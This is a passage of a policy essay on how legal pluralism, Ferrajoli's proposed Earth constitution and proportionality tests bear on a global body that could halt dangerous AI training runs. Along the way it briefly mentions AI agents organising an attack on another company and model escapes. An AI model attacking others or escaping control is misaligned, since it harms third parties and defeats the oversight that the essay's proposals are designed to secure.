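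The court kept Kadi's money frozen until 3 December because the listing might still prove justified, as Statewatch (2008) reported. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and relisted him a few days before the deadline. The lower court annulled that decision too in 2010, but the freeze continued while the Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain appealed.

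Meanwhile, in December 2009, the Security Council had created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, a step that Brick Court Chambers (2013) attributes to the European court's criticism. From 2011, her recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the committee unanimously rejected it or a member referred it to the Security Council. The UN removed Kadi's name on 5 October 2012, and the EU then did the same, according to *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi's EU listing*, a note by his lawyers, Carter-Ruck.

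The final judgment came in July 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) explains that the authority must prove its reasons for listing a suspect. Judges may examine secret evidence and decide whether the suspect can see it. One detailed and well-supported reason is enough to justify a listing, but the EU had produced no evidence for any of its reasons in Kadi's case.

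The conflict between the two legal orders therefore strengthened rights considerably. Other people on the same list as Kadi got access to the Ombudsperson, although those on the UN's other sanctions lists did not. But progress was slow, and Kadi's assets stayed frozen for almost eleven years, including four after he won in 2008.

Kadi's own case did little to disrupt the uniform application of UN sanctions, because the EU never released his assets while the UN still listed him. The larger effect is that the Security Council can no longer count on Europe to enforce a listing when the government that proposed it will not share its intelligence. Other regions can also refuse to enforce sanctions. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing UN sanctions on Libya unless the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing were tried in a neutral country, and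 Britain and the United States agreed to such a trial that August. In both cases the refusal led to a fairer procedure, but a government with worse motives could refuse in the same way.

### Principles without a summit

Kumm accepts that no single court needs to stand above the rest, but he denies that this leaves conflicts between legal orders to politics alone. In a 2004 article he proposed principles that judges in any legal order could use to decide whether to follow international law. Judges would start with a presumption in favour of obeying it, then consider whether there was good reason to decide the matter internationally, whether the procedure was open and accountable, and whether the result violates basic rights. In Kadi's case, the fact that terrorist finance crosses borders favours common action, but the UN had given him no hearing. A judge could refuse to enforce the listing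 for that reason and still accept the Security Council's authority in general.

This is an attractive account of what good judges already do, though it doesn't settle what happens when two of them weigh the same principles differently. Europe and the UN could tolerate such a disagreement for a decade, but a long training run may last only 100 days and could finish before the disagreement is resolved.

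Núñez Donald (2024) argues in *El retorno de la utopía* that Ferrajoli is more of a pluralist than his critics suggest. Ferrajoli rejects both a single world centre of law and the idea that national and international law are entirely separate. He wants many legal orders and, when they conflict, he wants the level that best protects rights to prevail. A global constitutional court would reduce the remaining disorder. He fears that without constitutional limits, pluralism could slide back towards the overlapping private and public powers that existed before the modern state.

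He also has an answer to Tully, which is that fundamental rights are universal only because the law gives them to everyone. Nobody has to believe in the values behind them, he argues, and demanding such belief would be illiberal. He adds that rights guarantee the equal value of all differences, protecting a minority from the majority and a dissenter from her own community.

Núñez Donald thinks this rebuts the charge of moral imperialism but gives up too much. If a right is universal only in its logical form, it is unclear why majorities shouldn't be able to override it. She would openly admit that the project depends on a moral commitment to equality. She also cites the Italian philosopher Ermanno Vitale, who points out that even treating the individual as the holder of rights is a choice that some philosophies reject. This is a serious difficulty for a charter of family law or property,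 but it matters much less for a rule against extinction, which would also protect peoples that put the community before the individual.

The conflict rule is harder to defend. Freezing a terrorism suspect's money may save lives, while releasing it protects his property and his right to a hearing, so both sides in the Kadi case could say their rule protected rights better. Núñez Donald accepts that the rule needs more content, and Furia (2023), in *Sulla politica, sul conflitto, sul pluralismo*, also counts pluralism among the problems Ferrajoli has left open. The rule would work best for AI as a minimum. If a global limit on dangerous training protected life better than a national law, the limit would prevail, and any country could still adopt a stricter one.

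### Constitutions inside an industry

The German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner looks for constitutions outside states. He thinks sectors such as finance, science and the internet each follow their own logic and tend to harm everything around them as they expand. A sector acquires a "civil constitution" when it develops rules for how it makes rules and uses them to restrain itself. Panels that settle disputes over internet addresses, for example, have weighed trademarks against free speech under rules that no parliament enacted.

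Teubner doubts that a sector will restrain itself without heavy outside pressure. He suggests that it may learn only after hitting bottom, as some addicts do. Governments could rescue the banks in 2008, but nobody would be left to rescue the AI industry after a catastrophe that killed everyone. AI developers would have to learn from a near miss instead, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Krisch objects more broadly that Teubner makes the fragmentation of law look inevitable and leaves little room for reform. He thinks Koskenniemi's remark that "pluralism ceases to pose demands on the world" fits Teubner better than anyone else.

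Avbelj (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society*, applies Teubner's idea to AI. He argues that control over territory, over particular functions and over cyberspace now overlap, so a single hierarchy of laws gives way to many coexisting legal orders. He also fears that states and technology companies have become a duopoly that leaves individuals less freedom. But he still ends up close to the constitutionalists, because he thinks that problems of this size need collective bodies, possibly even a world government, and that those bodies need limits. He only doubts that constitutionalism will be enough by itself at the global level. He also described AI as "weak", a label that hardly fits agents that have since organised an attack on another company.

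Simoncini (2026) makes a more practical proposal in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*. He worries about what he calls cybernetic power, the ability to govern people by controlling the information they receive, and it matters little to him whether a state or a company holds it. Because regulation after release usually comes too late, he wants engineers and lawyers to build constitutional values into a system while they design it, and to learn each other's professional language.

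Simoncini writes about freedom of thought, but his point about timing applies even more strongly to catastrophic risk. His remedy would be less effective there, because a well-designed frontier model does not protect anyone from a dangerous model that another company trains. A well-designed recommendation system, by contrast, protects the people who use it even if a rival's system manipulates its own users.

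### When the weakest regime sets the risk

The case for a patchwork of AI regimes is strongest where nobody knows the right rules. Jaria-Manzano, in *La constitución es un campo de batalla*, argues that a closed constitution does not suit an unstable planet, and prefers open, fragmentary law that develops through conflict. The same reasoning could apply to AI, which changes even faster than the climate. If Europe tests models one way and China another, each can learn from the other's mistakes, and if one regulator misses a risk or falls under the industry's influence, others are still monitoring the technology.

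Whether several regulators are safer than one depends on what each can do. Suppose each regulator misses a dangerous training run 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One global regulator | 10% |
| Three regulators, all of which must approve | 0.1% |
| Three regulators, any one of which can approve | 27.1% |

Pluralism makes people much safer if every regulator can stop a run, but less safe if a developer can take its plans to whichever regulator will approve them. The benefit is smaller in practice, because regulators that use the same tests will miss the same dangers. Requiring every regulator's approval also blocks more safe runs. If three regulators each independently refuse 10% of safe runs, 27.1% of safe runs would be blocked.

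Today's patchwork is closer to the last row, since a company needs permission at most from the country where it trains. Imagine ten countries that can train frontier models. The annual chance of causing a global catastrophe is 0.01% in each of nine countries and 1% in the tenth, which hardly regulates. The total risk is about 1.09% a year. Eliminating the risk from the nine careful countries would lower the total only to 1%, while reducing the tenth country's risk to the level of the others would lower it to about 0.1%.

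The economist Jack Hirshleifer described such "weakest-link" problems in 1983, using an island where each resident builds part of the sea wall and everyone's protection depends on the lowest part. Polio vaccination became a real example in 2003, when the Nigerian state of Kano suspended it amid rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries. Kano resumed the next year with vaccine made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country whose product people in Kano were readier to trust. Protection elsewhere depended on Kano vaccinating too, but Kano resumed only once it had some say in how.

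For now, the weakest AI regime matters only if somebody there can train a dangerous model. A country with no rules and no advanced chips adds almost nothing to the risk. But more countries will matter as algorithms improve, and strict rules in one country may push developers to another.

Pluralists have a partial remedy, which shipping already uses. Shipowners can register vessels in countries with lax rules, so in 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. The EU can similarly keep a model off its market if the developer has not tested it properly. However, a ship has to enter a port to earn money, while a developer can use a dangerous model internally without selling it.

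### Which duties have to be the same everywhere

Gregory Shaffer, an American law professor who reviewed Krisch's book on pluralism, thinks some hierarchy is sometimes preferable, depending on the context. For AI, the most useful way to decide is to ask who suffers if one country gets a rule wrong.

| Duty | Same everywhere? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train or release models above an agreed danger level | Yes, as a minimum | One breach could harm everyone |
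| To protect the weights of dangerous models from theft | Yes, as a minimum | One stolen copy can spread worldwide |
| To declare large stocks of chips and report escapes | Common definitions and deadlines | Inspectors must be able to combine the reports |
| To test models for dangers | No, beyond a required core | Different tests find different dangers |
| To compensate victims | Mostly no | Countries can repair ordinary harm in different ways |
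| To protect privacy and prevent discrimination | Mostly no | Most of the harm falls where the rule applies |

The common minimum is small, so a country could keep its own views on free speech, copyright and automated hiring, and even forbid models that the minimum allowed. This answers much of Tully's objection, because governments that agree on little else can agree not to let anyone cause a catastrophe. Krisch's worry about power remains, since the strongest states would have the most influence over the agreed danger level. Challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention could give weaker states some protection.

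Somebody would still need the last word on one question, which is whether a particular run may continue while governments disagree about it. If each country could decide for itself, the most permissive one would set the risk for everyone. A halt could remain in force during a challenge, as the freeze on Kadi's assets did, while the inspectorate gave its reasons and a court examined any secret evidence. The inspectorate should have to prove those reasons if it stops a run it has already licensed. The final ruling would also need a short deadline, because a developer wrongly stopped for eleven years would lose its business, and other governments would have good reason to ignore the next order.

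## Abuse of power by a global guarantor

An inspectorate and a court that could halt a training run during a dispute would have power over one of the most valuable industries in the United States and China. If they were strong enough to make both governments obey, smaller countries could hardly resist them, and anyone who captured the two institutions could dominate the world. If they were weaker, they could not guarantee protection against the states that host the frontier developers.

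Diplomats faced the same dilemma over nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority.

Whether a strong guarantor is worth having depends on how much it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe and how likely it is to become a tyranny itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year without a guarantor and 0.2% with a strong one, but the strong one has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the total annual risk falls from 1% to about 0.7%. If the chance of tyranny is instead 1%, the total rises to about 1.2%, and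 people would be safer with no guarantor. A weaker body that cut the risk of catastrophe only to 0.5%, with a 0.1% chance of tyranny, would bring the total to about 0.6%, which is better than the strong guarantor in both cases.

### Kant's fear and Dávila's criticisms

Kant changed his mind about how much power a global institution should have. In 1784 he wanted one that could make and enforce law. By 1793 he was distinguishing a world constitution with coercive power, which he warned could end in a "horrible despotism", from a federation without that power. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he recommended the federation and called the danger a "soulless despotism". He expected such a regime to collapse into anarchy eventually, because he thought laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, but a regime with the best AI for surveillance might last much longer.

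Ferrajoli says that his Federation of the Earth would be the federation of peoples that Kant hoped for. Dávila (2024), in *La Constitución de la Tierra*, argues that it is closer to the world state Kant feared. Ferrajoli's draft constitution gives coercive power to a Security Council, a global staff committee and several courts, whereas Kant's federation could not force its members to do anything. Dávila accepts that this power makes the draft more effective, because members could rely on one another to obey, but it is also what Kant feared about a world state.

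Democracy is one of the draft's protections against despotism. Article 34 says that a people's internal self-determination consists in democracy. Dávila argues that this assumes, as he thinks Kant did, that states with good constitutions at home will run a global institution well. He objects that the United States was a democracy when it took a large part of Mexico in the nineteenth century, and when it supported coups against the presidents of Guatemala and Chile in the twentieth. He adds that corporate lobbyists or extremists could gain control of the federation. AI developers would have an unusually strong reason to lobby the federation, since it could close them down.

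Article 34 also conflicts with article 59, which opens the federation to every state. If undemocratic states must stay out, the federation cannot bind China, one of the two main hosts of frontier AI. But Dávila warns that undemocratic states might try to spread their own model of government inside the federation if they are allowed to join.

Dávila last criticizes Ferrajoli's claim that states live in a state of nature, as people without a government would. He replies that the world already has human rights courts, treaties and non-binding declarations that states often follow, a condition the philosopher Thomas Pogge calls semi-juridical. The distinction affects how much people risk by submitting to a new authority. García Pascual cites Habermas's point that people in a state of nature have nothing to lose but their fear, while citizens of existing states already have some legal freedoms.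 A Dane therefore has far more to lose from a corrupt world authority than anyone in Hobbes's state of nature. For frontier AI, though, Ferrajoli's description is closer to the truth, because hardly any binding international rules limit what developers may train.

Dávila wants to improve the project rather than stop it. He ends with the philosopher Alberto Coronel's remark that with a global power of this kind "catastrophe would be probable, without it, catastrophe is guaranteed". But Coronel was writing about ecological collapse, and nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe is certain without a world authority, so the risk of abuse should count for more for AI.

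### Ferrajoli's answer and the monopoly of force

Ferrajoli denies that he is proposing a world state, and García Pascual quotes him as calling one improbable and not even desirable. Pallante explains in *Una Costituzione per il pianeta terra* that most legislative and executive power would stay with the member states. The new global bodies would mainly implement rights and punish violations. They would be separate from government and could not choose policies as a parliament does. The constitution would also bind them, since Ferrajoli holds that no public power in a constitutional democracy is above the law.

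This is a good answer for many of the bodies he proposes, since a tyrant could do little with a health agency that supplies vaccines or a court that can only annul laws. But formal separation can fail. Azzariti (2022), in *La Costituzione della Terra ha bisogno di una società globale*, points out that guarantee institutions are in crisis within states as well. In Poland, for example, the ruling party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own appointees even though the two were formally separate.

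The answer works much less well for the use of force. Pallante describes a plan to dissolve national armies and give the United Nations a supranational monopoly of force. The draft constitution is milder. According to García Pascual, its article 76 limits force to police functions and divides it between the global staff committee and the states' territorial institutions.

Police may be enough to arrest a company director, but not to enter a data centre that a large state has decided to defend. The United States has about 700,000 state and local police officers, while UN peacekeeping forces had a little over 100,000 uniformed members at their peak in 2015. Unless a global force could overcome American police, the guarantee would depend on American cooperation. But once national armies were gone, a force that strong could overcome almost any country's police.

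It is also unclear who would command this force. Dávila counts articles 71 to 90 as the provisions on guarantee institutions, which would put the staff committee outside the control of elected government. Democracies value independence in judges, but they normally want elected politicians to control armed forces. If the committee took its orders from the Security Council instead, government would control the force, and the separation between government and guarantee institutions would fail where people most need it. Furia also sees risks in the federation's intrinsically political nature. In an interview with Terzogiornale, Ferrajoli supported the abolition of weapons by citing Hobbes, whom he called the theorist of the absolute state. Hobbes is an awkward source for this argument because his sovereign was not subject to the law.

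### What prevention costs other rights

Even an honest guarantor would limit other rights. Inspectors checking how chips are used need records from data centres, and those records may reveal a hospital's patient data or a newspaper's investigation. Monitoring would also spread if algorithms keep improving, because dangerous training runs would need fewer chips, and a rule meant for a few giant companies would begin to cover universities and small firms.

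Financial surveillance has already grown in a similar way. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The government left that threshold unchanged for the next fifty years while prices rose about sevenfold, so the rule came to cover many more ordinary customers.

Limits on research and speech are harder to defend, because they can stop people from discussing the danger itself. In 1979 an American judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but the next year it supported publishing one paper in full and most of the other. An AI guarantor might likewise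 want to suppress a paper on how to train a dangerous model cheaply, and this would suppress the work of the scientists best able to criticise its rules.

A halt also interferes with property, since a company cannot use chips it has paid for. Because inspectors cannot safely publish everything that makes a model dangerous, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a halt was justified or the guarantor was favouring a rival.

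### Proportionality and compulsory reporting

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a limit on a right is lawful. An influential version comes from the Canadian Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Oakes* (1986). For example, a rule might require developers to confidentially report the location, dates and planned size of every training run above 10²⁵ operations before they start it. This would limit their control over commercial secrets and, slightly, their freedom of research.

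1. The aim must be important enough. Preventing mass death clearly is. But the guarantor has to define the aim precisely, because almost any measure could serve one as broad as "safe AI".
2. The rule must have a rational connection to the aim. Inspectors can hardly examine a run they don't know about, so reporting helps. It would miss small dangerous runs and developers who lie.
3. No gentler rule may work as well. Voluntary reporting is gentler but less reliable, as California's complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents suggests. Making every report public would be harsher, and inspectors would not need it.
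4. The benefits must outweigh the costs. Filling in a form costs a developer little, and the run can continue.

The reporting rule would probably pass the proportionality test, mainly because it imposes so little burden. A power to search any data centre without warning, or to ban papers on training methods, would be much harder to assess, because a court would need to know how likely a catastrophe is and how far the measure would reduce that likelihood. Sánchez Barroso (2023) observes in *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* that every step of the test after the first often depends on facts, so the test seems of little use when nobody knows them.

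Precaution and proportionality also tend to start from opposite assumptions. *Vulnerable*, a book on the law and ethics of Covid-19, contrasts civil rights law, which requires the government to justify a restriction, with public health, where the burden of proof traditionally falls on those who oppose one. A precautionary rule that obliges states to act despite uncertainty gives courts no standard for deciding how much freedom those states may take away.

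*Proportionality and precaution* (Friedman and Sangiuliano, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma for judges. If they demand proof, a government cannot act against a danger that nobody can yet measure, but if they accept less, they may end up approving whatever the government wants. In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada asked for "cogent and persuasive evidence". It later accepted a "reasoned apprehension of harm", but applied that standard unevenly, rejecting the fear that inaccurate polls would mislead voters while accepting that early election results from one part of the country could do harm elsewhere. Friedman and Sangiuliano note that no Canadian court pushed back against the government's Covid restrictions.

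Their solution is to make deference depend on how grave and how likely the harm is. Judges would defer most when both are high, least when both are low, and moderately when only one is high. They would apply this scale at every step of the test, and the government would always have to produce some evidence. Canadian criminal courts already reason this way. They have treated a 0.05% to 0.26% chance of transmitting HIV as significant, but not a 1% to 2.5% chance of transmitting hepatitis C, which they considered less serious.

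This scale is hard to apply to extinction. If judges multiply gravity by likelihood, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people equals eight expected deaths, and a government could defend extensive surveillance as saving eight lives per training run. Friedman and Sangiuliano instead suggest rough categories such as light, moderate and serious. But one in a thousand and one in a billion might then both count as low, although the first is a million times as likely. And because the gravity is always extreme, any measure against extinction would get at least moderate deference. Medical studies provided the HIV figures, but nobody has comparable data for an AI catastrophe.

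A rule from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy suits a global guarantor better. Under this rule, the more a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. Weak evidence would then be enough for a reporting duty but not for searches of private computers. Friedman and Sangiuliano discuss the objection that this rule could block a drastic measure against a real but poorly understood danger. That is a serious drawback, but people may reasonably accept it when the body asking for drastic powers does not answer to voters.

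Sánchez Barroso also considers having the legislature decide in advance what to assume when the facts are unknown. Early in the pandemic, scientists could not tell whether people without symptoms spread Covid, and restrictions on them looked proportionate only if they did. Friedman and Sangiuliano object that the assumption would then decide the case. They are right, but a legislature would at least make the choice openly. It could assume the worst when requiring reports but demand proof before allowing searches.

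Someone must still choose how much risk is acceptable. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has designed four tests of proportionality that an assembly of ordinary citizens could apply with expert advice. To be proportionate, a precaution must be permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. Some chapters of *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality* go further and argue for abandoning the proportionality test, on the grounds that other people's reasonable interests limit freedom from the start. On this view, a developer may have no right to impose a serious danger on others, so there would be nothing to balance. A court would still have to decide whether the danger was serious.

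Judges can also check how a government reached its decision, even when they cannot check the science. Sánchez Barroso cites a July 2020 case in which Austria's Constitutional Court annulled some Covid restrictions because the government had not recorded its reasons. A court could similarly require an AI inspectorate to record its reasons for every halt.

### Limits on the guarantor

A narrow mandate would limit the guarantor to models above the agreed danger level and forbid it to share what it learned with intelligence agencies, tax authorities or rival companies. The ban on sharing is needed because inspections can be used for spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. The commission that took over the inspections employed its own staff instead of borrowing inspectors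 from governments.

The mandate should also bar the guarantor from building or keeping frontier models. If it could halt everyone else's training while running the strongest model itself, it would have a monopoly that might be more useful to a tyrant than control of the police. Inspectors could test models on the developers' premises and leave without a copy.

Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record. Congress set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Officials used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That provision's expiry in 2015 helped to force Congress to end the programme, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Expiry dates would suit searches and other intrusive powers, but they would be dangerous for the ban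 on unsafe training because one powerful state could end the ban by blocking its renewal.

Inspectors could be required to get a judge's warrant before searching private premises or reading customers' data. Warrants are a weak protection when the judge hears only one side in secret. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, although its presiding judge said in 2013 that about a quarter of recent requests had changed substantially after the court questioned them. A guarantor's court should therefore appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue against each request. The court would also need to rule within hours, before anyone could move the model.

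The draft's single seven-year terms free officials from the need to please whoever could reappoint them. But an inspector who must leave after seven years will need another job, and may be tempted to favor AI developers because they pay well. A ban on working for them for several years afterwards, with a generous pension, would reduce that temptation. Frequent turnover also gives more influence to permanent staff, who know the institution better, so the rules on later employment should cover them too.

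The best protection is probably to divide the powers, so that nobody can find a violation, rule on it and send in the police.

| Power | Who holds it | What the holder may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Set the danger level and the budget | An elected assembly | Decide on a particular run |
| Inspect models and order a short halt | The inspectorate | Extend the halt or keep a copy of the model |
| Issue warrants and confirm or lift a halt | An independent court | Open investigations or command police |
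| Send police and cut the power | The host state | Let the run restart without the court's permission |
| Withhold chips and market access | The other member states | Act before the court finds that the host has disobeyed |

A dishonest inspectorate could then stop a run for a week or two, but it would need a court order to stop it for longer and national police to enforce that order. Dividing the powers also gives honest officials more opportunities to refuse. The division would fail if one superpower controlled the appointments to several of these bodies, so no state should have a large share of the appointments to more than one.

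This arrangement needs no global police force, and it avoids most of what Kant feared. It could stop a company in a country whose own courts and police obeyed the ruling. If a superpower's government ordered its police to protect the data centre, the other members could cut off its supply of new chips, but the chips already inside would keep running.
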